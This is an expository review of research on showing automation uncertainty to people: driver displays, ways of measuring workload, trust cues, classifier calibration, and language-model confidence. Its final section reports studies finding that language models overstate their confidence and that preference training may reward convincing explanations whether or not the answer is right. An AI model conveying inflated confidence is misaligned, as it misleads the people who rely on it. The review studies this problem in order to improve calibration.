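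Fourteen drivers tried the belt in a simulator, with and without simulated sensor problems and poor visibility. They understood the signal that swept around the waist and used it when they needed it. Krüger and colleagues conclude that the signal made the system useful even when it could not locate vehicles exactly. But these drivers were steering the car themselves, so the experiment does not show whether someone busy with another task would interpret the signal in time.

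Designers can also mark uncertainty on the view through the windscreen. The 2026 paper on multi-session assessments describes studies of such overlays. In one, colours marking the parts of the scene that the car had recognised improved situation awareness without changing trust or mental load. In another, showing the car's planned path increased trust, but showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental load. Kunze warns designers to consider workload when they display separate uncertainties for functions such as steering and speed control.

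*Uncertainty on Display* (2025) notes that displays of low confidence have reduced drivers' trust and made the system less usable for them, though its own experiment was with pedestrians who met automated vehicles. Lower trust may lead to disuse, where drivers stop using the automation in conditions it handles well, but the experiments with the heartbeat, the light strip and the belt did not measure this.

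### Continuous display or takeover request

A takeover request is much less demanding than a continuous display because the driver can ignore the car until the request comes, and then knows what to do. In the icing research, command displays had a similar advantage over status displays when the advice was right.

In the heartbeat experiment, drivers handled the takeover request better after they had seen uncertainty rise. They had already begun to watch the road, so they had longer to understand the traffic before they had to steer through it. Kunze and colleagues deliberately made this understanding necessary by having a second vehicle pass on the right, so that drivers had to avoid both vehicles. Both groups received a takeover request, so the experiment does not show that a continuous display can replace one.

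A request also depends on the car detecting its own failure in time. In the experiment, a car at 70 mph covered the 90 metres of visible road in about three seconds. If the fog hid everything beyond that distance and the driver did not slow down, the simulated car issued its request about four seconds before any driver could have seen the stopped vehicle.

A real car with sensors impaired by the same fog might detect the vehicle too late or not at all. The driver would then have at most three seconds to respond and no takeover request. A continuous display could still help, because the car would only need to recognise that fog makes it unreliable, not detect the vehicle it is about to hit. This may be the best argument for a continuous display, but testing it would require failures without a takeover request.

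Kunze also proposes that once high uncertainty has made drivers alert, they should have the chance to take over instead of waiting for a sudden failure. This would turn some emergencies into planned handovers. But drivers would also sometimes take over when the car could have coped, and designers would have to weigh these takeovers against the failures avoided. His drivers' heart rhythms suggested that they were more alert at high uncertainty with both displays, and he cautions that repeated periods like this could become unpleasant.

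### From one simulator session to daily use

Before the heartbeat experiment, drivers practised for 30 to 40 minutes, including several emergency manoeuvres. The experimenters also told them that the automation could fail and what would happen when it did. The drivers were new to automated driving but probably better prepared for a failure than someone who has owned such a car for a year without incident.

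They also saw the display's highest reading and a failure within the same 20 minutes. On real roads, high uncertainty would usually pass without a failure. Suppose someone commutes for an hour a day, 250 days a year, and the display shows high uncertainty for 5% of that time, or 12.5 hours a year. If the car fails once in every 100 hours of high uncertainty, the driver will see one failure in eight years. Like operators whose alarms are nearly always false, this driver may learn to ignore the display.

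The experimenters varied only fog, which drivers can see for themselves. A display might be more useful when the car has trouble with something less obvious, such as worn lane markings, but drivers would find it harder to judge whether the warning was reasonable. The volunteers were also fairly young, with an average age of about 31 in the heartbeat experiment and 27 in the light strip experiment, and Kunze does not consider the light strip group representative of drivers in general.

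Kunze describes one study that came closer to daily use. Large, Burnett and colleagues (2019) had people make a simulated 30-minute commute on five consecutive days, doing whatever they liked while the car drove. For one group, a screen on the centre console showed the state of each sensor in green, amber or red. In an emergency on the fourth day, this group was significantly faster to look at the road and put a hand on the wheel.

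The result suggests that the benefit can last for at least a few days, even when people choose their own distractions. But a hand on the wheel and a glance at the road show only that a driver is ready to take over, not whether the driver then avoids the collision. The heartbeat experiment did measure collision avoidance, but after a single drive.

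## Measuring what a confidence display costs in attention

Reading a confidence display takes attention. Drivers, for example, kept checking a heartbeat shown on the instrument panel. A display can also save attention by letting operators check the raw data (the readings or images behind the advice) only when the aid is unsure. *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* describes the same two possibilities for robots that explain themselves, whose explanations can spare people from guessing or give them more to process.

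A single workload score combines the attention a confidence display takes with the attention it saves. If the score stays the same after designers add the display, operators may have ignored the display, or they may have spent ten seconds a minute reading it and ten seconds less checking the data. In the second case, a display they could read faster would save them time.

### When the display pays for itself

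Suppose an aid gives six pieces of advice a minute. Reading the confidence label on each piece takes one second, and checking the advice against the raw data takes four seconds and reveals any error. In ten minutes, the aid marks 40 pieces of advice as high confidence, of which 38 are right, and 20 as low confidence, of which 12 are right, for a total of ten errors.

| Operator | Reading labels (seconds per minute) | Checking data (seconds per minute) | Total | Errors caught (of 10) |
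|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display, checks everything | 0 | 24 | 24 | 10 |
| No display, checks half at random | 0 | 12 | 12 | 5 |
| Display, checks only low confidence | 6 | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| Display, still checks everything | 6 | 24 | 30 | 10 |

An operator who used to check everything can save ten seconds a minute with the display, but will miss two errors. One who used to check half the advice spends two more seconds a minute and catches three more errors, which is about seven seconds of attention per extra error. Checking more advice at random would take 24 seconds per extra error, because only one piece of advice in six is wrong. A third operator reads the labels but does not act on them, so the display only adds work.

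Let r be the time it takes to read a label and k the time it takes to check the data. Let s be the share of advice the operator checks without the display, and q the share with it. The display saves time when

r < (s − q) × k

For the operator who used to check everything, the right-hand side is two-thirds of four seconds, so the display saves time if a label takes less than about 2.7 seconds to read. With one-second labels, the display stops saving time once the operator has to check three-quarters of the advice. Whether a display saves time therefore depends partly on how much operators checked before they had it, which experimenters can only learn from a group without the display.

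### How often an operator should look

In the example, advice arrives in separate cases. But operators who watch a continuous process have to decide how often to look at each source of information, and researchers have models of how they should decide.

In the 1960s, John Senders treated an instrument as a signal that varies at a limited speed. To follow it fully, an observer has to look at least twice in each cycle of its fastest variation. If a confidence reading can rise and fall within ten seconds, the operator has to look every five seconds, which takes 20% of the available time if each look lasts one second. Smoothing the reading so that its fastest cycle takes a minute reduces this to one look every 30 seconds, or about 3% of the time, but the operator will learn of a sudden drop later.

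Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, describes an automated pilot that constantly reassessed a dogfight, often in less than a second. The developers of a display for fighter pilots found that they had to slow the changes on it to a pace people could perceive.

Senders's rule treats all changes as equally important. Christopher Wickens's SEEV model includes four influences on where people look: salience (how much something stands out), the effort of looking there, expectancy (how often something happens there) and value (how much it matters). Expectancy and value determine where operators ought to look. Salience and effort can make them look elsewhere, for instance when a flashing label draws their eyes although nothing has gone wrong.

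When an aid's confidence drops, errors become more likely, so the model predicts more looks at the raw data. A simple calculation shows how many more. Suppose errors occur at a rate of λ per second, each second that an error goes unnoticed adds a loss of c, and each look adds a loss of a. An operator who looks every T seconds will notice an error after T/2 seconds on average, so the loss per second is

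a/T + λcT/2

This is lowest when T = √(2a/λc). If confidence falls from 95% to 80%, errors become four times as common, so the operator should look twice as often, for example every 10 seconds instead of every 20.

The benefit of adjusting in this way is small. Suppose the aid spends half its time at each level, a look takes one second, and each second of looking counts as one unit of loss. An operator who always knows the level and adjusts loses an average of 9 units a minute. An operator who doesn't know the level does best by looking about every 13 seconds at both levels, and loses about 9.5 units. Looking at the confidence display for just one second each minute would add one unit of loss, which is more than the 0.5 units or so that the display saves. If errors became ten times as common, rather than four times, the saving would be about 1.6 units a minute. A continuous display is therefore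 worth reading only if the aid's reliability varies a lot or people can take in the display almost without looking.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki used this kind of reasoning to question claims that operators are complacent. Even someone who looks at the best possible intervals will miss some faults, so a missed fault does not prove that they looked too seldom. The long gaps between looks in the engine-monitoring experiment would show complacency only if they were longer than the best schedule required. Similarly, checking the raw data less often may be sensible when confidence is high.

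### Four kinds of measure

Experimenters usually measure workload in one or more of four ways.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | How demanding the work felt | Which part of the work was demanding |
| Performance on another task | Whether the display left too little attention for other work | A cost that people offset by trying harder |
| Eye movements | Where people spent their time | Whether they understood what they saw |
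| Pupil size and heart activity | Changes in effort or stress, without interrupting the task | What caused the changes |

The most common workload rating is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). People score mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration, usually after a session, and experimenters average the scores. A whole-session average can hide short peaks. Suppose a display adds two points to an operator's workload during two busy minutes and removes half a point during eight quiet ones. The average stays the same, even though the display adds workload when the operator is busiest.

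More frequent ratings can reveal such peaks. Participants in the uncrewed-vehicle experiment gave a rating after each mission, but a continuous task has no natural break. Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024) explain in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* that older versions of the MATB paused so operators could fill in the NASA-TLX. Their version instead sounds a tone and gives operators ten seconds to rate their workload from 1 to 10 while they continue the task. They call this an imperfect solution, and answering the prompt is a small extra task.

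Performance on a second task is closer to what matters in practice, but it can be hard to interpret. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* describes an inverted U, in which people perform worst when they have too little or too much to do. If a display makes someone slower at the second task, they may be overloaded, or the display may have made their main task so easy that their attention drifted. People can also keep up with the second task by doing worse on the main one, so experimenters need to measure both.

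Eye movements give the most direct estimate of reading time. Multiplying the share of gaze time on the display by 60 gives the seconds per minute in the example above. The time between looks shows how long a change could go unseen. Transitions, or movements of the gaze from one area to another, can show whether people act on the display. If they often look from a low-confidence label to the raw data, but rarely from a high-confidence label, they are probably using the labels to decide what to check. The length of each look is harder to interpret, because people may look longer at something useful or something hard to read.

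Pupils widen when people concentrate, but they also respond to light. If a new panel makes the screen brighter, pupils may shrink even as the work gets harder. Heart rate rises with stress and movement as well as mental effort. A low-confidence warning may alarm an operator who can read it instantly, so a faster pulse is not proof that the display was hard to use.

### Aviators with an extra panel

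Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, used all four kinds of measure with 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators performed the Army's version of the MATB, in which they did a tracking task, managed fuel, followed radio instructions, and responded to lights instead of watching engine gauges. When a computer model estimated that their workload was too high, an automated system either suggested taking over a task or simply took it over. When the estimate was too low, the system either suggested handing a task back or simply did so.

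Each aviator completed four ten-minute blocks, two with a transparent display and two with an opaque one. The transparent display had an extra panel that showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the system would act. It also gave aviators some control over how the system made its decisions. The opaque display had only the switches for automating each task.

The panel displayed the automation's state and rationale, not its confidence. The system's target reliability was also constant, at 85% for tracking and 80% for the other tasks. Aviators could not use the panel to decide which of the system's actions to check, so it could not save attention in the main way a confidence display is expected to.

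Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparency increased workload, because a combined test of ten measures showed a significant difference between the displays (p = 0.002). The table shows eight results averaged over both ways of handing over control. The last two come from the researchers' measures of situation awareness.

| Measure | Opaque | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX (0–100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |
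| Rating during the task (1–10) | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Pupil size, change from rest | +9.3% | +5.6% |
| Heart-rate variability ratio, change from rest | −18.7% | −14.1% |
| Score for responding to lights | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Multitasking coefficient | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Revisits to the tracking task | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Revisits to the fuel task | 2.4 | 2.1 |

Neither rating differed significantly between the displays, nor did pupil size or heart-rate variability. Of the ten workload measures, only the score for responding to lights and the multitasking coefficient differed significantly when tested individually.

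Both of those differences seem to contradict the conclusion. Vogl and colleagues describe higher raw values of both measures as better performance, and the averages are higher with the transparent display. Before the analysis, they reversed the signs so that larger numbers would mean more workload. They then combined the measures into a function that gave large positive weights to these two, and interpreted a high value of the function as efficient work, although with the signs reversed it should mean the opposite. So either the conclusion or the published averages appear to be wrong.

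A result on situation awareness has a similar problem. The experimenters sometimes froze the task and asked aviators to predict what would happen next, such as how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt. Vogl and colleagues write that the opaque display improved these predictions, but the average scores were 0.29 with the opaque display and 0.63 with the transparent one. Aviators understood the current situation better with the opaque display, scoring 0.78 compared with 0.70 with the transparent one.

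The eye movements are the best evidence that the panel took attention from other work. When aviators had the panel, they looked back at the tracking task about 19% less often and the fuel task about 12% less often, and both differences were significant. Their scores on those tasks did not differ significantly, so they may have lost little by looking less often. The researchers' gaze measures do not include the time aviators spent looking at the panel, which is needed to calculate how much attention the panel took.

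How researchers interpret a look also depends on their assumptions. Vogl and colleagues treated more frequent looks at the fuel task as a sign of better awareness, but more time spent looking at it while it was automated as a sign of distrust. The same glance could therefore raise an aviator's awareness score and lower their trust score.

Vogl and colleagues recommend showing transparent information only on request during demanding flights, and they advise designers to avoid persistent confidence readouts. However, they did not test a persistent confidence readout, and the direction of their results is uncertain, which weakens their more general advice too.

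### Earlier experiments on transparency

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and reached a more favourable conclusion. They found that transparency could improve awareness and performance without adding workload when people evaluated an aid's proposals or supervised automation. Only two experiments found an increase in workload. The others that reported results on it found either no change or a reduction.

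The two exceptions show that the result depends heavily on the measure. In one, people monitoring a robotic squad member took longer looks at the display when it gave more information. In the other, people supervising a robot rated their workload higher on the NASA-TLX, mainly for physical demand, although the display had only added text. The experimenters thought participants might have counted the extra reading as physical work.

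Workload ratings can also fail to reflect a drop in performance. In a study by Skraaning and Jamieson, licensed nuclear operators monitored automation that ran much of a simulated plant. When two extra displays showed what the automation was doing, the operators did not report more workload, but they detected fewer deviations in the plant and verified less information. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the separate displays may have drawn attention away from the plant. In two other experiments in Skraaning and Jamieson's study, some of the information about automated components appeared beside those components, and the operators reported less workload.

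The review covers transparency in general, not only displays of uncertainty. Twelve of the 17 experiments used people who were not experts in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. The published statistics were too uneven for van de Merwe and colleagues to combine the results quantitatively, so they could only count how many experiments found each kind of effect.

### No significant difference does not mean no cost

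Such a count can be misleading when the experiments are small. Suppose a display adds five points to the NASA-TLX, and ratings differ between people with a standard deviation of ten points, which is close to the spread in the Army experiment. An experiment with 15 people in each group would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding a significant difference. On average, seven or eight out of ten such experiments would report no difference, even though the display added workload in all of them.

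The experiments that found reduced workload are better evidence, because a display that always added workload would rarely produce a significant reduction. They suggest that some displays save effort, but they do not show that the other displays required no extra effort.

Experiments are more sensitive when each person uses both displays. Suppose that in the Army experiment, the difference between each aviator's average ratings for the two displays had a standard deviation of eight points across aviators. With 24 aviators, the 95% margin of error would be about 3.4 points. The observed difference of −0.4 would be compatible with anything from a reduction of nearly four points to an increase of three.

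To show that a display adds no important workload, experimenters need an equivalence test. They first decide on the largest difference that would not matter, then test whether the true difference is smaller than that. In the usual version, the 90% confidence interval has to lie entirely within the chosen limits. On the same assumptions, the interval for the Army experiment would run from about −3.2 to +2.4. It would pass with limits of five points either way but fail with limits of two. (If only an increase matters, only the upper limit counts.)

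Narrow limits require many more people. The table shows how many people an experiment needs for an 80% chance of passing when the display makes no difference. The numbers are based on a standard deviation of eight points for differences within a person and ten points for ratings between people.

| Limits on the NASA-TLX | Each person uses both displays | Different people use each display |
|---|---|---|
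| 5 points either way | About 24 people | About 70 in each group |
| 2 points either way | About 140 people | About 430 in each group |

Experimenters have to set the limits before they see the results, or they could choose limits that the results happen to satisfy. They also have to justify the limits, which is hard to do for a three-point difference on the NASA-TLX. It is easier to decide whether a pilot can spare two seconds a minute or whether missing one more failure in 100 is acceptable.

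A measure also has to leave room for performance to get worse. Pilots in both groups of the icing experiment missed every equipment failure, so an equivalence test that ignored this problem would have passed with any limits. The test should also include the busiest conditions in which operators will use the display, because reading it may take no attention from other tasks in a quiet period but a great deal in an emergency.

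### Giving a cue only when trust seems wrong

Designers can reduce reading time by drawing attention to an aid's reliability only when operators seem to misjudge it. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested this online with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants either let the drone judge the image or judged it themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather but 50% in a storm. Participants' own judgements were right at least 80% of the time in both conditions.

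The program inferred that participants trusted the drone too much if they let it judge an image during the storm and had done so at least once at the previous two checkpoints. Four groups then received a cue, while a fifth never did. All five groups could always see an indicator of the drone's current reliability.

| Cue | Judged by the participant, good weather | Judged by the participant, storm | d' in the storm |
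|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 0.38 |
| Warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 0.52 |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 0.61 |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 0.54 |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 0.92 |

d' measures how well each participant and the drone together distinguished images with potholes from those without. The written message, which warned that the choice might not be a good idea, was the only cue that was clearly better than no cue. Participants who saw it judged significantly more images themselves in the storm and had a significantly higher d'. They were right 72% of the time, compared with 60% without a cue, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups.

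Participants without a cue barely changed their behaviour, even though the reliability indicator fell and they could see and hear the storm. They may not have looked at the indicator, or may have seen it without connecting it to their choice. Eye tracking could have distinguished these explanations.

Okamura and Yamada's results suggest how the attention a cue demands might change over time, although they did not measure workload. The written message appeared for 45% of its group at the tenth checkpoint and 7% at the fifteenth, because most people had stopped relying on the drone. The cartoon eyes appeared for 47% and then 63%, so they kept interrupting people without changing what most of them did.

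The written message also gave people more work. The experimenters expected an inspection to take about 15 seconds by hand and 10 with the drone, so raising the share of manual inspections from 22% to 63% would add about two seconds per checkpoint. This would look like a drawback on a workload score, although the extra manual inspections were the purpose of the message.

This experiment does not show that an occasional cue can replace a continuous display, because every group had the indicator. The experimenters also excluded 78 of the 194 participants because they steered the drone off course and ran out of time. Those who found the task hardest might have responded differently to an interruption. The program could detect excessive trust only because the experimenters already knew that people would outperform the drone in the storm. In practice, designers would have to estimate both the aid's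 accuracy and the operator's, and a wrong estimate would lead to bad advice or needless interruptions.

Taylor's developers showed pilots whether their automated aircraft was on the offensive, neutral or on the defensive. The pilots found this useful, but some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. For autonomous ships, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, propose going further by adjusting what the system explains, and when, to the remote operator's estimated state.

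That would require measuring one person's workload from moment to moment, which is much harder than finding an average difference between groups. Vogl and colleagues consider physiological signals currently too noisy and too variable between people for this. Their own system instead calculated workload from the tasks on the screen, which is possible in a simulation where the computer knows every task the operator has to do.

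## AI models whose stated confidence may be wrong

The aid in the vehicle experiment was right 90% of the time when it was "highly" confident because the experimenters designed it that way. A real aid has to estimate its own confidence, and the estimate can be wrong. Marusich and colleagues point out that confidence displays can help people adjust their trust only if accurate measures of confidence exist, and that methods for measuring an AI model's uncertainty still have many gaps.

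### How a classifier produces a probability

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several categories. Many classifiers calculate a score for each category and then turn the scores into probabilities. Suppose an icing aid gives wing ice a score of 2.0, tail ice 1.0 and no ice 0.1. The usual method, the softmax function, raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

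P(wing ice) = e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.0 + e^0.1) = 0.66

The aid therefore displays "wing ice" with 66% confidence, which leaves 24% for tail ice and 10% for no ice.

This formula does not ensure that diagnoses given 66% confidence are right 66% of the time. The three probabilities also add up to 100% for any input, even if the real problem is a broken sensor, for which the aid has no category. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident.

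### Measuring calibration

Researchers measure calibration on cases where they know the right answer. They sort the cases into bins by the model's stated confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of cases the model got right. The table shows 1,000 invented cases, each with two possible answers.

| Stated confidence | Cases | Average confidence | Right | Share right | Gap (points) |
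|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 100 | 55% | 54 | 54% | 1 |
| 60–70% | 100 | 65% | 60 | 60% | 5 |
| 70–80% | 200 | 75% | 132 | 66% | 9 |
| 80–90% | 200 | 85% | 148 | 74% | 11 |
| 90–100% | 400 | 96% | 336 | 84% | 12 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |share right − average confidence|

Here it is 9.4 percentage points. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 12 points. It is more useful when a confident mistake could be very harmful.

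Even a perfectly calibrated model may not separate right answers from wrong ones, so researchers also use the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The model in the table has an AUC of about 0.65.

### Recalibration

Designers can correct a model's probabilities without retraining it. They compare its confidence with its accuracy on a separate set of cases, then use the result to adjust later figures. The simplest method groups cases by confidence and replaces each figure with the share of correct answers in its group, so this model would display 84% instead of 96%. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the data. Isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls as the original confidence rises, which makes it more flexible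 but also more likely to fit chance patterns in a small set of cases.

Temperature scaling divides all the scores by the same number before turning them into probabilities. Dividing the icing aid's scores by two would lower its confidence in wing ice from 66% to 50%. Wing ice would still have the highest probability, so the diagnosis would not change.

These methods can work very well on familiar data. Nizri and colleagues trained one neural network to forecast rain in Australia and another to predict whether borrowers would repay loans. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE from 8.9 to 0.8 points for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans, with almost no change in accuracy.

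The correction matters when it moves advice across the operator's threshold for accepting it, which is 80% if accepting wrong advice is four times as harmful as rejecting good advice. An operator using the uncorrected figures in the table would accept the 200 cases marked 80–90%. Because 52 of those are errors, accepting them all gives a loss of 208 (52 × 4), whereas rejecting them all gives a loss of 148, one for each correct answer.

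### Why calibration can fail on unfamiliar inputs

Recalibration assumes that future cases will resemble the ones used to make the correction. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence on each of 1,000 cases and gets 900 of them right. In 950 of the 1,000 cases, the images resemble its training data, and it gets 880 right (93%). The other 50 come from a new type of scanner, and it gets only 20 right (40%). The model is calibrated over the whole set, but its confidence is far too high for the new scanner. If a hospital buys more of these scanners and they come to supply 30% of the cases marked 90%, the model will get only about 77% of the cases marked 90% right.

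Operators most need the confidence figure when they use the new scanner, because experience with the old one is a poor guide to the model's accuracy there. But the new scanner is also where the designers have few cases with which to calibrate the figure.

Marusich and colleagues describe a common distinction between uncertainty from the data, as with a blurred image, and uncertainty from the model, as can occur with an image from an unfamiliar scanner. A classifier may give a blurred image similar scores for two diagnoses, so its confidence is low. But it may give a sharp, unfamiliar image a high score for one diagnosis simply because the image shares a few features with its training images.

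### Better-matched trust without better decisions

Even well-calibrated confidence does not always improve decisions. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early experiment with a real classifier, in which 72 online workers predicted whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight attributes of each person, such as age and occupation, and how often people with each attribute earned that much. After making their own prediction, they could keep it or use the model's. Half of them also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people, and the researchers had checked that these figures were accurate.

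Workers who saw the model's confidence used its predictions more often when confidence was above 80%, while workers who did not see it used them about equally often at every confidence level. The display had the same effect when workers had to decide whether to use a prediction they could not see. Showing confidence therefore helped workers match their trust to individual predictions, but it did not significantly improve their final accuracy.

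The workers were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%. When the model was confident, the workers usually agreed with it already, so following it could improve few of their answers. The model was more accurate than the workers at every level of confidence, so replacing its doubtful predictions with theirs would, on average, have lowered accuracy below 75%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that showing a model's confidence may help more when people have information the model lacks. They tried to create this situation by giving some workers a model that did not use marital status, the most important attribute. But that model was almost as accurate as the full one (83% compared with 84% on test data), so knowing marital status probably gave workers little advantage. Each of the eight versions of the experiment also had only nine workers.

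A follow-up with nine more workers replaced the stated confidence with a chart of how each attribute had affected the prediction. The chart did not help the workers match their trust to individual predictions.

### Whether calibration changes what people do

Nizri and colleagues used their rain and loan models to test whether people respond differently to calibrated probabilities. They compared five versions of each model's figures:

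- the original probabilities
- probabilities calibrated with isotonic regression
- calibrated probabilities, adjusted for how people perceive probability
- original probabilities with the same adjustment
- figures like those in the third version, paired with random outcomes

The adjustment comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make decisions under risk. According to the theory, people treat very small probabilities as larger than they are and very large ones as smaller. The perceived probability, w, depends on the stated probability, p:

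w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Nizri and colleagues set γ to 0.71, an estimate for US respondents from an international survey. With this value, people treat a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 10% as about 17%. To make an event with a 90% chance feel like 90%, the display would have to show about 97%.

In the rain experiment, 150 online workers saw the model's forecast for each day and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan experiment, 175 workers read about each borrower and rated how likely they were to approve the loan. They then saw the model's probability of repayment and could change their rating. They earned small bonuses for good decisions. In both experiments, each person saw 20 cases with one version of the figures, learned the outcome after each case and rated their trust in the model.

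Calibration alone had little effect. Trust did not differ significantly between the four versions with real outcomes, and workers' ratings followed the calibrated figures about as closely as the original ones. The correlation between the model's predictions and workers' ratings was highest when the figures were both calibrated and adjusted. It was significantly higher than with every other version, except in the loan experiment, where it did not differ significantly from the correlation with the adjusted but uncalibrated figures.

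The similar trust is unsurprising, because 20 cases are too few to reveal a calibration error of nine points. For a model that is 80% accurate, the share of correct predictions in a sample of 20 has a 95% margin of error of about 18 points.

The higher correlation does not show that people made better decisions, because someone who follows a model more closely also follows its errors more closely. The adjustment also spreads the figures further apart, which can raise a correlation by making differences between cases easier to see. The version with random outcomes had similarly spread figures but a much lower correlation, so the spread alone was not enough to produce the higher one. The spread could still have helped when the predictions were informative.

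The adjusted figures are also no longer calibrated. Only about 90% of cases displayed as 97% would turn out as predicted, and Nizri and colleagues' approximate formula would display these same cases as more than 99%. An operator who takes such a figure literally might skip a check that a 10% risk of error would justify. Nizri and colleagues cite a study by Vodrahalli and others in which exaggerated confidence improved people's accuracy with AI advice. That could happen when people give good advice too little weight, as participants in the colour task did, but it would do harm when they already trust the advice too much.

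### Overconfident and underconfident advice

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports a clearer effect of miscalibrated confidence. In the study, 126 people identified whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was always 70% accurate, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

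| | Underconfident (60%) | Calibrated (70%) | Overconfident (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who identified the AI's calibration error | 29% | – | 26% |
| Rate of adopting the AI's advice | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice (points) | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |

Most people with a miscalibrated AI thought its confidence was about right, and trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. The overconfident AI led to more misuse than the calibrated one, and the underconfident AI led to more disuse. A calibration error of ten points in either direction reduced the benefit participants got from the advice by about 40%.

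This result does not necessarily conflict with that of Nizri and colleagues, who measured correlation. If every confidence figure rises by ten points and people's willingness to follow the advice rises equally in every case, the correlation stays the same. Nizri and colleagues could therefore have missed an effect like the one Li and colleagues found.

In a second experiment with 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave them feedback while they practised on ten photographs. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the miscalibration. With the overconfident AI, the misuse rate was 32%, compared with 41% in the first experiment, but the disuse rate was 80%, compared with 73%. With either miscalibrated AI, accuracy was not significantly higher than in the first experiment.

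People had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its stated confidence, although the answers were as accurate as before. The wording may have contributed. Participants read that an overconfident AI might claim 90% confidence and be right only 70% of the time, a 20-point gap that was twice the actual one. A more precise message, such as "subtract ten points from the confidence", might have done less damage. But a designer who knows the size of the error can usually correct the displayed figure instead.

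### Confidence from language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and use the highest as the model's confidence. Users normally see only the text. A designer can prompt the model to include a percentage or a phrase such as "I am not sure", but the model generates these as text too, and they may not match the token probabilities.

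Another method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model generates its answers. If eight of ten answers give the same diagnosis, the estimated confidence is 80%. Ten answers take about ten times as much computing as one, and a program has to recognise when differently worded answers mean the same thing. The estimate measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it in all ten answers.

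*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a model's default explanations convey its confidence. Using only the text, 301 participants estimated how likely answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o were to be correct. The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the default explanations did this less well, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, and generally overestimated the answers' accuracy.

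Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered participants' confidence, and phrases such as "I am sure" raised it. The researchers then looked only at responses where the phrase happened to match the model's own probability. For these responses, participants' estimates were better calibrated and more accurately distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that matched phrases would help, although no participant used a system that always matched its phrases to its probabilities.

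Matched phrases still did not improve participants' own answers. The questions were too hard for most of them, and when they replaced a model's answer, they were right only 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. As in the income experiment, knowing when to doubt the model did little to help people who had no better way to answer.

These models are now old, but more recent research shows that stated confidence is still a problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports how confident models said they were in each of four options when only one could be right. The four figures should add up to 100%, but their total averaged between about 135% and 315%, depending on the method. The total was higher when the researchers presented the answer as the model's own than when they presented it as the user's.

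A model's stated confidence also depends on whether it uses words or numbers. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it used words and in 80% when it used a numerical scale. A number is easier to compare with a threshold, but this doesn't help if the model gives the top value almost every time.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a small set of components inside the models studied. The effect of these components depended on which answer the model had given, but largely not on whether that answer was right. Changing only the ten most influential components greatly improved calibration. The paper also cites evidence that training on human preferences can make overconfidence worse. One possible reason, according to Steyvers and colleagues, is that people prefer detailed and convincing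 explanations, so this training may reward such explanations whether or not the answer is right.

Stated confidence can still contain useful information. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a pilot study of one medical model, found that the model's confidence varied between cases and was not arbitrary. If a model's confidence figures are too high but tend to be higher for right answers, recalibration can make them useful. But recalibration can only substitute the model's average accuracy if the model marks nearly everything "certain".

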